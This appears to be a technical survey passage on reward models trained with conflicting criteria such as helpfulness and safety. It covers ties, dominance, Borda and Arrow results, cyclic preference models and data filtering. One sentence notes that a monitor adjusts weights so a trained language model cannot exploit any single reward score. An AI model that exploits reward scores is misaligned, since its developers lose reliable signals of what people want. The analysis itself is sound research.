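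### Stating the criterion before comparing

Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, object that representing an unsettled preference as a distribution does not settle it. They propose specifying a context first, such as a criterion or a description of the user, and then asking which response is better. "Judged on safety" would favor C, and "judged on how much work it saves me" might favor A. Each label then has one winner, and the two labels no longer contradict each other.

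Their analysis shows that the error in a predicted margin is at most the model's error when it is given the right context, plus the change in its prediction when it infers the wrong one. If a model predicts accurately when given the right context, the remaining task is to identify that context.

To measure the first part, they had GPT-4 Turbo write more than 20,000 examples in which the preference reverses with the context. One prompt asks for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. One criterion favors verified facts about nutrition and history, and the other favors attention to the economics of the food industry. Without the contexts, every pair would be labeled both ways, and no reward model could predict the winners better than chance.

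Existing models used the added context but sometimes gave it too little weight. After fine-tuning on these examples, a model with 7 billion parameters predicted preferences in context better than the much larger GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3 70B. The examples are synthetic, and Pitis and colleagues acknowledge that they made the preferences easy to judge once the context is known. They found that 16 to 32 of a user's choices were enough to infer a useful profile, so a developer may not always need to ask for the context.

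### Training only on dominance

A developer who wants to keep an ordinary reward model can instead leave conflicts out of the data. In the wasp example, this would keep A over D and drop the other five pairs. The share of pairs dropped rises quickly with the number of criteria. If the criteria are independent and never tie exactly, one response dominates in half of random pairs with two criteria, a quarter with three, and about 6% with five. Dominance is more common when the criteria tend to agree.

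Exact ties on some criteria also greatly affect how many pairs qualify. *GPDPO* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trains language models to call software tools, with one reward for correct calls and another for the length of the model's reasoning, up to a limit. For each prompt, the model writes four responses. An earlier method, GD²PO, ignores any response that is above the group's average on one reward and below it on the other. GPDPO recovers some of the lost information by training, with a logistic loss, on pairs in which one response dominates the other and at least one of the two was ignored.

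In one training run with the earlier method, 52,421 such pairs met the definition of dominance, but only 6,374 would have qualified if the winner had to be better on both rewards. A run with GPDPO gave nearly the same counts, 52,631 and 6,338.

| Version, with a 1.7-billion-parameter model | Correct answers out of 597 |
|---|---|
| Earlier method, without recovered pairs | 62.5% |
| Recovered pairs ordered by total reward | 61.8% |
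| Recovered pairs with both rewards better | 63.5% |
| Recovered pairs ordered by dominance | 65.0% |

The version that ordered pairs by total reward, which produces a winner even when the rewards conflict, did worst. This fits the view that conflicts shouldn't become strict preferences, but the evidence is weak because each figure comes from one training run and the top and bottom rows of the table differ by only 15 questions. In three other settings, the gains over the earlier method were between 0.8 and 2.0 points.

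Dominance is risky when the list of criteria includes a spurious feature, because pairs that are otherwise tied become preferences for that feature. In 29,229 of the 52,421 pairs, or 56%, the responses were equally correct and the winner had the higher length reward. Advocates of tie training would label such pairs both ways if they considered length spurious.

Agnihotri (2025), in *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization*, tested a more direct version by training DPO only on pairs where the reward models agreed on the winner. On a task with separate rewards for helpfulness, humor and harmlessness, it scored 0.18, 0.09 and 0.11, while DPO using a weighted combination of the rewards scored 0.04, −0.09 and 0.08. Agnihotri's own method scored higher still, at 0.39, 0.22 and 0.17. It maximizes one reward while keeping the others above chosen thresholds, so it doesn't need to discard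 the conflicts.

### A deployed system still has to choose

Defenders of a single score reply that even if two responses are incomparable, a chatbot still has to respond when someone asks about a wasp nest. It can ask a question or describe both options, but it must still decide how much space to give the insecticide and how prominent to make the warning. They conclude that some relative weighting of helpfulness and safety must guide those decisions.

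Each alternative also contains a trade-off between the criteria. In the model of Drago and colleagues, if a judge picks either A or C, the odds that the pick is A depend on the sum of the leads. The developer must also choose weights for the learned rewards to decide how the agent acts. The cautious rule of Siththaranjan and colleagues trades helpfulness for safety through the choice of the lowest 1%. Xu and colleagues add their dominance pairs to a main loss that weights all the rewards equally, and Agnihotri sets the trade-off through the thresholds. A scalar reward model trained only on dominance pairs will also rank A against C, and the trade-off it applies will depend on which pairs are in the data.

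Gaps in preferences can also lead to bad sequences of choices. Suppose a system can switch freely between incomparable responses. It could move from A to B and then to D, ending up with a response worse than A on both criteria. A single score rules this out, because no series of switches between equal scores can end at a lower one. A system without a single score would need an extra rule, such as never accepting a response dominated by one it has already passed over.

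The reply shows that someone must set an exchange rate, but not that tied labels should set it. A developer who records the criteria separately can choose the rate openly, use a different one for a professional exterminator than for a parent of small children, and change it later without collecting new labels. Labeling A and C both ways sets the rate during training instead. A is four points more helpful and C is two points safer, so if the score is a weighted sum of the two criteria, treating the responses as equal makes one point of safety worth two points of helpfulness.

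## Whether ties between criteria fit on one scale

A single tie always fits on one scale, but it implies a usable exchange rate between helpfulness and safety only if it is consistent with the rest of the data. Small invented examples show where it is inconsistent. In these examples, each response's score can change independently unless stated otherwise, so any misfit comes from the labels, not the size of the network.

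### An improvement that leaves the tie standing

Suppose response A scores 3 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, and B scores 1 and 4. A+ is a better version of A that scores 4 and 1. A+ dominates A, while B is incomparable to both. A pipeline that labels a pair as a tie whenever neither response dominates will record a strict preference for A+ over A and ties for the other two pairs.

This is the pattern behind the small-improvement test, and no set of scores fits it exactly. The best fit matches each response's total wins. With half labels, A+ has 1.5 wins from two comparisons, B has 1 and A has 0.5. By symmetry, B's score lies halfway between the other two, at a distance $x$ from each that satisfies

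$$\sigma(2x)+\sigma(x)=1.5,$$

which gives $x\approx0.76$. With two-way labels at full weight, the condition becomes $\sigma(2x)+2\sigma(x)=2$, and $x$ falls to 0.53.

| Labels for the two ties | A+ over A | A+ over B | B over A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half labels | 82% | 68% | 68% |
| Two-way labels, full weight | 74% | 63% | 63% |

The model ranks A+ first, B second and A last, although B was never judged better than A or worse than A+. Reinforcement learning can turn these small gaps into large ones. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives the ideal result of training with a penalty for drifting from the reference model. Training multiplies each response's original probability by $e^{kr}$ and rescales, where $r$ is the reward and $k$ sets how strongly the reward changes the probabilities. With half labels and $k=5$, the probability of A+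 relative to B grows about 44-fold, although the two were tied in the data.

A relation is called quasi-transitive when strict preference is transitive but ties are not. Amartya Sen introduced the concept in 1969. The standard illustration, adapted from a 1956 paper by Duncan Luce, involves only one criterion. Someone can't tell 7 grams of sugar in a cup of coffee from 8, or 8 from 9, but prefers 9 grams to 7. These judgments produce the same labels as A+, B and A, and therefore the same fitted scores. The fitted order of 9, 8 and 7 is correct for the sugar and recovers a difference the drinker couldn't taste, but B's place in the middle has no such basis. The labels alone don't show which case applies.

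Quasi-transitive ties are common when criteria conflict. If two criteria rank three responses independently, with no equal scores, a third of the possible patterns have one dominating pair and two ties, as here. The labels for a set of responses fit on one scale only if the responses fall into layers of tied responses, with each response dominating all those in lower layers. Two-thirds of random sets of four responses fail this condition, as do 87% of sets of five.

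When a dataset has only two responses per prompt, such conflicts arise only between prompts, through the parameters that all the scores share.

### Two ties with different exchange rates

Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of helpfulness and safety, with weights $h$ and $s$, and is trained on three pairs from different prompts. One pair has a strict preference, and the preferred response scores one point higher on both criteria. The other two pairs are ties. In both, the first response is one point more helpful, but it is one point less safe in one tie and three points less safe in the other.

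With unrestricted scores, all three pairs would fit, since they share no responses. The weighted sum can't fit them all. The first tie requires $h=s$, so a point of helpfulness is worth one point of safety. The second requires $h=3s$, so a point of helpfulness is worth three. With half labels, the loss is

$$-\log\sigma(h+s)+\log\!\Big(2\cosh\tfrac{h-s}{2}\Big)+\log\!\Big(2\cosh\tfrac{h-3s}{2}\Big).$$

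The following table gives the weights that minimize it, and the result with two-way labels at full weight.

| Labels for the ties | Weight on helpfulness | Weight on safety | Exchange rate | More helpful response wins, first tie | More helpful response wins, second tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half labels | 1.52 | 0.65 | 2.35 | 71% | 40% |
| Two-way, full weight | 1.16 | 0.49 | 2.35 | 66% | 42% |

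The fit gives the two responses in each tie unequal scores. The rate of 2.35 is closer to 3 than to 1 because the second tie has a larger difference in safety, so a change in the safety weight affects its margin more. Counting each tie twice shrinks both criterion weights by about a quarter but hardly changes the rate.

The conflict also limits the size of the weights. With either tie alone, both weights could grow without limit in the ratio that the tie requires, and the margin of the strict pair would grow with them. With both ties present, any increase in the weights widens the margin of at least one tied pair. The ties therefore limit the weights on helpfulness and safety, rather than those on spurious features as in tie training.

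Judges whose ties imply two exchange rates may still be coherent, because safety may have diminishing returns. One more point of safety could be worth a point of helpfulness when a response is dangerous, while it could take three more points to be worth the same when the response is already fairly safe. A neural network can learn such a curve, or a rate that depends on the prompt, if the data shows where each rate applies. Otherwise it will learn a compromise that fits neither judgment.

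When a judge weighs two responses and finds them equal, the tie implies an exchange rate between the criteria. A tie implies no such rate if the pipeline labels every incomparable pair that way, because the label would be the same if the second response were ten points safer. The rate the reward model learns then depends on which incomparable pairs happen to be in the training set.

### A majority of criteria can form a cycle

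So far the strict preferences have been consistent with one another. With three criteria, these preferences can contradict each other even if every criterion ranks the responses consistently.

| Response | Criterion 1 | Criterion 2 | Criterion 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Y | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Z | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Suppose response X beats Y on criteria 1 and 3, Y beats Z on criteria 1 and 2, and Z beats X on criteria 2 and 3. A judge who prefers whichever response wins on more criteria will prefer X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. In *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns*, May (1954) used experimental evidence and theoretical arguments to question whether utility theory, which requires transitivity, can describe many real economic preferences. In *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems*, Colaço Carr, Panangaden and colleagues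 (2026) credit May with observing that preferences based on several features are often intransitive, and give the example of a robot judged on position, speed and stability.

If a pipeline enters one label per criterion, each pair gets three labels, split two to one. The labels form a symmetrical cycle in which every response wins three of its six comparisons, so the fitted scores are equal. The model therefore predicts 50% for each pair, although one response wins 67% of the labels. The average loss is 0.693 per label, compared with 0.637 for a model that could match the data. Replacing the three labels with one majority label per pair would also give equal scores, but with a larger misfit.

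The labels record only which response is ahead on each criterion, so the equal rewards don't depend on each row of the table adding up to 6. If X scored 9 on the first criterion instead of 3, every label would stay the same, and the rewards would still be equal. Siththaranjan and colleagues contrast this with fitting numerical ratings by least squares, which recovers the average rating over the hidden contexts. If X scored 9 and each criterion had the same number of ratings, least squares would give X an average of 4 and the others 2.

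Two criteria are enough for a cycle if the judge switches between them. Tversky's 1969 example uses job applicants scored on intelligence and experience. In equal units, their scores are (2, 6), (3, 4) and (4, 2). Suppose an employer chooses by experience when intelligence differs by one unit, and by intelligence when it differs by more. The first applicant beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first. The two-point safety rule that produced a cycle among the wasp responses works the same way.

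Researchers dispute how often people really hold cyclic preferences. Critics re-examined Tversky's data and more than 20 other studies and concluded that they contained no unambiguous evidence of such preferences. If someone's ranking changes between occasions, the options they choose most often in each pair can form a cycle even though each choice follows a consistent ranking. The same thing happens among X, Y and Z, with the ranking changing between criteria instead of occasions.

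The same explanation may apply to AI judges. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026), researchers repeatedly asked language models to choose between items from a fixed set. The combined choices contained cycles, but the researchers recovered several coherent rankings behind them. A cycle in AI-generated labels therefore doesn't prove that the judge has no stable standards, because it may be applying several.

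### Why the fitted scores follow Borda scores

A general theorem holds that Bradley–Terry training ranks responses in the order of their Borda scores. A response's Borda score is the average probability that it is preferred to the others it could be compared with. The ranking of A+, B and A and the three-way draw among X, Y and Z are both instances of this theorem. In the first example, with ties counted as half, the scores are 0.75 for A+, 0.5 for B and 0.25 for A. In the cycle, all three are 0.5.

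Halpern and colleagues give a short proof. Fix a prompt, and suppose the pipeline draws both responses in each comparison independently from the same distribution $q$. Let $P(y\succ z)$ be the probability that response $y$ is preferred to $z$, with half of any ties added. The condition that the fitted scores match each response's wins then becomes

$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{z\sim q}\big[P(y\succ z)\big]}_{\text{Borda score of }y}=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim q}\big[\sigma(r_y-r_z)\big].$$

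The right-hand side increases with $r_y$ and is otherwise the same function for every response, so responses with higher Borda scores get higher rewards, and responses with equal scores get equal rewards. Halpern and colleagues trace this equation to Zermelo, though he and several later authors assumed that the preferences themselves followed the Bradley–Terry model. The theorem doesn't need that assumption, so it applies to cycles and conflicting criteria.

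Ranking responses by raw win rate requires every response to face the same mix of opponents. Suppose F loses to E 75% of the time and beats G 75% of the time, while H faces only G and beats it 60% of the time. Raw win rate would wrongly rank H above F, since H has won 60% of its comparisons and F only 50%. The fitted scores put F ahead of H by 0.69 because F's losses came against a stronger opponent.

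The theorem also assumes unrestricted scores, unlimited data and training that reaches a finite minimum. Siththaranjan and colleagues guarantee the finite minimum by adding a small penalty on the squared scores. A real reward model meets none of these assumptions exactly. It is trained on a few comparisons per prompt and must generalize from them, so the Borda ranking describes what would minimize the loss under the assumptions, not what any particular network will learn.

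According to Halpern and colleagues, Borda scores favor broadly acceptable responses over those with both strong support and strong opposition, and critics complain that this rewards blandness. That tendency can disappear when there are only two criteria. If one criterion ranks the responses in the reverse order of the other, every response wins half of its comparisons, so a compromise scores no higher than either extreme.

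Some developers take a majority vote on each pair before training, which discards the size of the majority. Halpern and colleagues note that the fitted model then follows the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by how many majority contests they win.

### Arrow's theorem with criteria as voters

A different training loss wouldn't remove the underlying difficulty. In 1950 Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule for combining voters' rankings can meet a short list of reasonable conditions. The theorem applies equally well to criteria. It concerns rules that take each criterion's ranking of at least three responses and produce one overall ranking, in which ties are allowed but must be transitive. No such rule can satisfy all of the following:

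- It works for every possible combination of rankings.
- If every criterion favors one response over another, so does the overall ranking.
- No single criterion always gets its way.
- The overall order of two responses depends only on how the criteria order those two.

The last condition is independence of irrelevant alternatives. Each way of labeling conflicts gives up something on this list or steps outside the theorem.

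| Method | What it gives up |
|---|---|
| Safety decides, with helpfulness only as a tiebreaker | No single criterion always gets its way |
| The majority of criteria decides | A transitive result |
| Dominance decides, and every other pair is a tie | Transitive ties |
| Bradley–Terry training on one label per criterion | Independence of irrelevant alternatives |
| A weighted sum of numerical ratings | Nothing on the list, but it needs more than rankings |

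The third method, which ranks pairs by dominance and treats all others as ties, is called the Pareto extension rule. Sen showed that it is the only rule that fits suitably strengthened versions of Arrow's conditions if ties needn't be transitive and no criterion counts for more than another. If the result must be transitive but may leave some pairs unranked, a parallel theorem leads to dominance alone, with the other pairs incomparable. The two rules give the same strict preferences and differ only in whether the remaining pairs are tied or incomparable, which is also what people dispute when they disagree about labeling a conflict as a tie.

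A reward model trained on the Pareto extension rule's output can't reproduce it, because the model's scores make ties transitive. Training restores a single ranking but loses independence. For example, suppose we add two worse versions of A to A+, A and B, with scores of (2, 1) and (2, 0), both incomparable to B. The pipeline compares every pair once and uses half labels for ties.

| Responses in the training set | Predicted chance that A beats B |
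|---|---|
| A+, A and B | 32% |
| With the (2, 1) response added | 50% |
| With both responses added | 63% |

A and B are judged tied in every row. The prediction changes because A dominates the new responses while B only ties with them, so A's Borda score rises and B's stays at 0.5. A reward model can therefore score a helpful response above a safe one because the training set happens to contain several inferior versions of the helpful one.

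Halpern and colleagues describe a related weakness, sensitivity to near-duplicates, as especially natural for language models. Sampling many responses to a prompt often yields the same answer in many wordings. The number of wordings depends on the sampling method and is little evidence of what people want, but it can affect the rewards.

Arrow's theorem doesn't apply to the weighted sum, because this method uses how far apart two responses are on each criterion. The weighted sum therefore needs an exchange rate between criteria, which has to be chosen or estimated. Arrow's theorem also doesn't imply that conflicts between criteria are common. If the criteria mostly agree on how to rank the responses to a prompt, several of these methods will give the same ranking.

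### Models that can represent cycles

Another option is to stop requiring a single score for each response. The most direct method is to use a model that reads both responses together and predicts which one is better. This model can represent any pattern of preferences, but ranking many responses requires comparing every pair, and its prediction can change with the order in which the responses appear.

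Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, proposed the general preference model, which reads each response only once. It gives each response a list of coordinates instead of one score. In the simplest version, the coordinates are a point on a circle, and the margin between responses $i$ and $j$ is

$$m_{ij}=\lambda\sin(\theta_j-\theta_i),$$

where θ is a response's angle and λ sets the strength of the preferences. Swapping the responses reverses the sign, as it should. With X, Y and Z placed 120 degrees apart and λ = 0.8, each margin around the cycle is 0.69, which gives exactly the 67% that a scalar reward couldn't match.

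On one circle, B can't tie with both A+ and A while A+ beats A. A zero margin requires two responses to be at the same point or directly opposite each other, so if A+ and A both tie with B, they also tie with each other. With two circles, the model can place A+ and A at different points on one circle and B on the other, which makes both ties exact and still lets A+ beat A. More coordinates therefore allow intransitive ties as well as cycles.

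*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* examines another limitation of a single circle. No response on the circle can beat every member of a three-response cycle, because a response beats only those less than half a turn ahead of it, and three responses that form a cycle can't all be within that half turn. Additional circles allow such a winner for some cycles, but any fixed number of circles rules it out for others. The paper's hybrid model avoids this by adding an ordinary scalar reward. A large enough reward puts the winner ahead of every member of the cycle.

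To test whether these models can learn cycles, Zhang and colleagues built datasets from UltraFeedback's ratings of instruction following, honesty, truthfulness and helpfulness. They labeled each pair by one criterion, chosen so that the labels formed a cycle, for example comparing A with B on honesty and B with C on helpfulness. The general preference model predicted 100% of the labels correctly on all four datasets. The Bradley–Terry model scored about 62% on three and 50% on the fourth.

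Zhang and colleagues compare the Bradley–Terry results to random guessing, but the right comparison for a cycle of three is 67% accuracy, since a ranking can agree with at most two of the three preferences. On three datasets, the scalar Bradley–Terry model came close to that limit. The datasets had only 216 to 363 examples each, all selected for being cyclic, so they test what the models can represent but don't measure how often cycles occur.

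On ordinary preference data, the advantage is less clear. Zhang and colleagues raised accuracy on RewardBench from 74.9% to 82.3% with a 2-billion-parameter model, but only from 90.6% to 91.9% with an 8-billion-parameter one. On the harder RewardBench 2, *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* found little difference between the general preference model and Bradley–Terry. With the larger model, the two scored 70.08% and 70.10%, and the hybrid scored 70.95%. The hybrid also did best on questions with several equally correct answers, at 74.5% against 73.5%. Every reported score on these questions is a multiple of 1/102, so the lead is one question.

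Extra coordinates can also capture things other than conflicts between criteria. When Zhang and colleagues trained a language model against the smaller general preference model, its win rate after three rounds was 48.3%, compared with 44.2% for a model trained against a Bradley–Terry reward. But its answers were 20% longer, and after a correction for length its win rate was lower, at 37.7% compared with 42.2%.

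A system without a single score also needs a different definition of the best behavior. Colaço Carr and colleagues call a policy, a rule for how the system acts, optimal if no other policy would be preferred to it on average. Such a policy always exists in the setting they study, even when preferences are cyclic, though it may have to act at random. Among X, Y and Z, the optimal policy chooses each response a third of the time. Among A+, A and B, an optimal policy never chooses A, and any mixture of A+ and B is optimal. Unlike the fitted reward, this solution rules out the dominated response without imposing an order on the tied ones. Colaço Carr and colleagues also prove that finding an exact solution takes polynomial time, as it does with scalar rewards.

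Some of these methods reintroduce weights at the next step. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a language model on the separate scores from each circle, but it combines them into a weighted total for each update. A monitor adjusts the weights during training to keep the language model from exploiting any one score.

### Filtering out the contradictions

Most developers keep the scalar reward and clean the data instead. For example, to rank language models, Huang and colleagues reword each test prompt in several ways and discard the versions whose comparisons contain too many inconsistent loops. The comparisons among A+, B and A form such a loop, so this kind of filter could discard judgments that are all correct.

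Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) give a much larger example in *Skywork-Reward-V2*. They collected 40 million preference pairs, mostly from public datasets, and kept 26 million. They first trained a reward model on about a million pairs that people and AI judges had checked, then used it to screen the rest. If the model gave the recorded winner more than a 50% chance, they kept the pair. Otherwise, AI judges decided the pair again, using similar examples that people had labeled.

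A second filter used another reward model, trained only on human-verified labels. A pair passed if its label agreed with that model and with either the AI judges or the first reward model. About 5 million pairs passed without further labeling.

The second filter would turn a tie labeled in both directions into a strict preference, because a reward model agrees with only one of the two entries unless it scores the responses exactly equally. The filter would also break every cycle, since labels that all agree with one set of scores can't form a cycle. The remaining data would therefore fit on one scale partly because the filter uses a model with only one scale.

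The filtering improved the reward models. In an early version of the project, adding 12 million uncurated pairs produced no gain over the starting model, whereas adding curated pairs raised accuracy steadily. Adding the discarded pairs with their labels reversed raised the final 8-billion-parameter model's average on seven benchmarks from 85.8% to 88.6%. These gains are good evidence that many of the contradictory labels were mistakes, but weaker evidence about conflicts between criteria, because the benchmarks mostly test whether a model prefers a known better answer.

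For each pair, a language model wrote a guideline describing which qualities mattered for that prompt, and the annotators could correct it. In a comparison of annotation methods, labels from people who saw only the conversation and the two responses raised the average score by 0.4 points. Adding the guidelines and related information raised it by 1.1 points, and the full procedure, which included search engines and other tools, raised it by 3.2. For a prompt like the wasp nest one, a guideline that puts safety first would settle the conflict before anyone compared the responses, so the pair would enter the training set with a single winner.

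## Whether the learned reward still ranks a dominating response higher

A reward model can't reproduce every tie between criteria, but it might still rank the clear cases correctly. In the wasp example, A is both more helpful and safer than D, so any sensible score should put A ahead. Whether the trained model keeps that order depends on which pairs the training set contains and how freely the model can score each response.

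### A guarantee when every pair appears equally often

Suppose a training set compares every pair among $m$ responses once, with a strict label when one response dominates the other and a half label otherwise. If each response's score can move independently, a dominating response always gets a higher reward than the one it dominates. This follows from comparing the two responses' win counts.

1. Dominance is transitive, so A dominates everything that D dominates. A also dominates D itself, which gives A at least one more strict win than D.
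2. Any response that dominates A also dominates D, and so does A. D therefore has at least one more strict loss than A.
3. A response's total, with ties as half-wins, is half of its comparisons plus half the difference between its strict wins and strict losses. A's total is therefore higher than D's by at least one.

Both responses have $m-1$ comparisons, so A has the higher Borda score and, by the Borda theorem, the higher reward. A penalty on squared scores doesn't change the order.

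The guarantee covers only the order, so the margin can be small. Without a penalty, A's margin over D is at least $4/m$, because a response's predicted wins rise by at most $m/4$ for each unit of score. For the four wasp responses, the fitted scores give A a 74% chance of beating D. If A and D were compared with 98 responses that tied with both and with one another, the margin would be only 0.04, and A's chance would fall to 51%.

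Two-way labels at full weight also preserve the order, although tied pairs count twice and the Borda theorem no longer applies. At any margin, the upward push on a response's score is largest for a strict win, smaller for a tie, and smallest for a strict loss. A's result against every third response is at least as good as D's. If A's score were no higher than D's, the total upward push on A would therefore be stronger than the push on D. But both totals must be zero at the minimum of the loss function, so A's score must be higher.

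Social choice theorists call Arrow's condition on unanimous preferences Pareto optimality, or unanimity. A more demanding property, pairwise majority consistency, requires that if the majority preferences on all pairs form a ranking, the result is that ranking.

Bradley–Terry training can violate majority consistency even with unrestricted scores. In an example from *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025), two people rank red over green over blue, and three rank blue over red over green. Blue beats each of the other colors by three votes to two. But red gets 7 votes in total across its two comparisons, compared with 6 for blue and 2 for green, so red gets the highest reward. The fitted scores give red a 58% chance of beating blue, although 60% of the people prefer blue.

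### Missing and rare comparisons

The guarantee can fail when some comparisons are missing. For example, four responses might have these helpfulness and safety scores: a (4, 2), b (3, 1), e (2, 4) and c (1, 3). Response a dominates b, and e dominates c. The other four pairs are incomparable.

Suppose the training set contains only three comparisons: e is preferred to c, a ties with c, and b ties with e. The ties pull a's score towards c's and b's towards e's, while the strict preference puts e above c. As a result, b scores higher than a, although a is better on both criteria. With a penalty of 0.005 times the sum of the squared scores, the model gives b a 96% chance of beating a. Adding more copies of the same comparisons would only raise that probability.

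Adding the comparison of a with b restores the order. With half labels, a and e each have 1.5 wins from two comparisons, and b and c each have 0.5. The best fit gives a and e one score and b and c a lower one, and the higher-scoring response has a 75% chance of winning in each of the four pairs. This ranks the two dominance pairs correctly, but the two ties should be at 50%. With two-way labels at full weight, all four probabilities fall to 67%. Adding the two remaining ties, a with e and b with c, doesn't change the fit because the model already scores the responses in each tie equally.

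The direct comparison also has to appear often enough for the model to rank a above b. Suppose each of the other three comparisons appears 100 times with half labels. If a over b appears only 10 times, the model's predicted probability that a beats b is about 15%. That probability reaches 50% at about 36 appearances. Below that number, the model ranks b above a, even though the training data includes a over b and nothing in the data directly contradicts it.

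Many preference datasets have only two responses per prompt, so most of the comparisons the guarantee requires are missing. The model has to infer the order of those pairs from features the responses share.

Shared features can help the model rank a dominating response higher. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of helpfulness and safety, and the training set again contains only e over c and the two ties. The best fit gives the criteria equal positive weights and predicts that a beats b 67% of the time, even though a and b are never compared in training. The model has learned from e and c that being better on both criteria is good, and it applies this to a and b.

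### How a linear reward can reverse a unanimous preference

Shared features can also cause the opposite problem. In a linear reward model, a fixed network turns each response into a list of features, and training fits one weight per feature. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) proved that such a model can violate both Pareto optimality and majority consistency, even with complete rankings from every voter. The theorem covers the Bradley–Terry loss and a broad class of other convex losses.

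The counterexample has two features and three main responses: P at (2, 1), Q at (1, 1) and R at (0, 0). Two-thirds of the labels come from a criterion that ranks P over Q over R, and one-third come from a criterion with the reverse ranking. The best fit spaces the three scores evenly. The first feature's values (2, 1 and 0) are already evenly spaced, so it gets a weight of about 0.47 and the second feature gets a weight of zero.

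Ge and colleagues then add a nearly identical copy of each response. The copy of R, called R′, has slightly less of the first feature and slightly more of the second. Suppose it is at (−ε, ε/2), where ε is tiny. The first criterion is the first feature plus four times the second, so R′ scores ε higher than R. The second criterion is the negative of the first feature, so R′ again scores ε higher. But the learned reward depends almost entirely on the first feature, with a positive weight, so it ranks R above R′.

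The unanimous pair can't correct this, because R and R′ are so similar that their margin stays near zero whatever the weights are. Their comparison therefore always adds about $\log 2$ to the loss. Changing the weights enough to reverse their order would increase the loss on the other pairs more than it would reduce the loss on this one.

In the published version of the example, the first criterion weights both features equally, which would make it rank R higher. The heavier weight used here on the second feature fixes this. Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026) also point out in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* that the proof contains an incorrect value and that correcting it establishes the theorem.

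### A limited budget for the weights

Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, explain the failure by the size of the weights. They treat written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, as the voters. Pareto optimality matters more here than with a large group of people, because a few principles will often all agree on a pair, which hundreds of people rarely do.

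When two principles disagree about a pair, their opposite labels keep its margin from growing without limit. If the feature differences within the disputed pairs together cover every direction of the feature space, this limits every weight. Hollender and Kraiczy compare the result to a finite "budget" divided among the comparisons. Comparisons that are common, or whose responses have very different features, most influence how training divides it.

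An example with a single judge, whose preferences contain no conflict, shows the effect of a budget that limits the weights. The three responses are K at (1, 0), L at (0, 0) and M at (−0.1, 0.1). The judge weights the two features by 0.5 and 1, which gives scores of 0.5 for K, 0.05 for M and 0 for L. Without the budget, training could multiply the judge's weights by a large number and fit all three comparisons almost perfectly.

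Suppose the weight vector must have length 1. The differences between K and the other two responses are at least seven times as long as the difference between M and L, so training sets the weights almost entirely to separate K from the others. The best weights are about 0.998 and 0.055, which rank M below L, contrary to the judge's preference.

### Polynomials and small neural networks

Hollender and Kraiczy proved that Pareto optimality and majority consistency can fail even with a more flexible reward model, one whose reward is a polynomial of any fixed degree. In their construction, one principle has two-thirds of the votes and favors the first feature, while the other favors the second. Across most of the responses, the second feature falls faster than the first rises, so the two principles rank those responses differently.

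Training mostly follows the majority, so it pushes the reward to rise with the first feature in the disputed comparisons. A reward of minus the sum of the two features does this, because the second feature falls by more than the first rises. This reward fits the disputed comparisons as well as any set of scores could, but it penalizes both features, which the principles value. If one response has slightly more of both features than a near-duplicate, it is better under both principles, but the reward ranks it lower.

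With enough responses in suitable positions, no other polynomial of the same degree fits the disputed pairs equally well. The construction needs 4 responses for a linear reward, 8 for a quadratic one and 112 for one of degree ten.

A similar construction works for neural networks with one hidden layer of standard units if the width is fixed at two or more and the parameters have a suitable finite limit. It uses 27 responses for a width of two and 1,683 for a width of ten. For these networks, the theorem covers only Pareto optimality.

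The theorems imply that for each model size, some training set causes a violation, but not that every large training set does. A large enough network can score each response in a given set independently, and the guarantee for equal comparisons then applies. Hollender and Kraiczy think real training is unlikely to reach such an unconstrained optimum.

Richer features remove one cause of failure. If the features can't distinguish A from D, the two get the same score however many judges prefer A. According to *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, richer features reduce this kind of loss but also expose more comparisons that no single score can fit. In its experiments, the total excess loss was often lowest with features of intermediate size. This probably reflects limits on fitting the score, because a model with richer features could ignore the extra ones and do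 at least as well.

### Ways to preserve dominance

Hollender and Kraiczy also asked what kind of comparison data would prevent violations with a linear reward. They describe each comparison by the difference between the two responses' features, which has a direction and a length. If the directions are spread uniformly and the lengths are all equal, the learned reward is Pareto optimal for every pair, including pairs that were not in the training data. The only condition on the principles is that at least two of them point in different directions.

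The proof uses the symmetry of the data. For weights of a given size, a principle's loss depends only on the angle between the weights and that principle. If the weights reverse a comparison on which all the principles agree, turning them towards the preferred direction, without changing their size, can bring them closer to every principle at once. That lowers every principle's loss, so the original weights were not the best fit.

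Even when the directions are uniform, violations can still occur if feature differences are longer in some directions than in others, for example when their lengths trace out an ellipse. GPT-6 completed the proof of that counterexample. A developer can make the lengths equal by dividing each feature difference by its length before computing the loss. Making the directions uniform may require reweighting the data or collecting more comparisons.

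Majority consistency can fail even in this ideal setting, but Hollender and Kraiczy question whether it is desirable there. With two principles, it requires the reward to follow the first completely if that principle gets 51% of the votes, and to switch completely to the second if the first gets 49%. A developer may prefer a compromise that changes gradually with the vote share.

Another approach is to change how the model aggregates the labels. Training on one majority label per pair restores majority consistency for linear rewards, but Ge and colleagues proved that any linear rule that uses only the majority labels can violate Pareto optimality. Their own method ranks responses from the top down. For each position, it considers the responses that a linear reward could put there without reversing a unanimous preference, and picks the one that wins the most majority contests. This method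 satisfies both majority consistency and Pareto optimality if each voter's ranking is linear in the features.

### When opposite labels help and when they harm

Tie training depends on the same limit on the weights. The limit applies to the weight for length if the tied responses differ only in length, and to the weights for helpfulness and safety if they differ in those.

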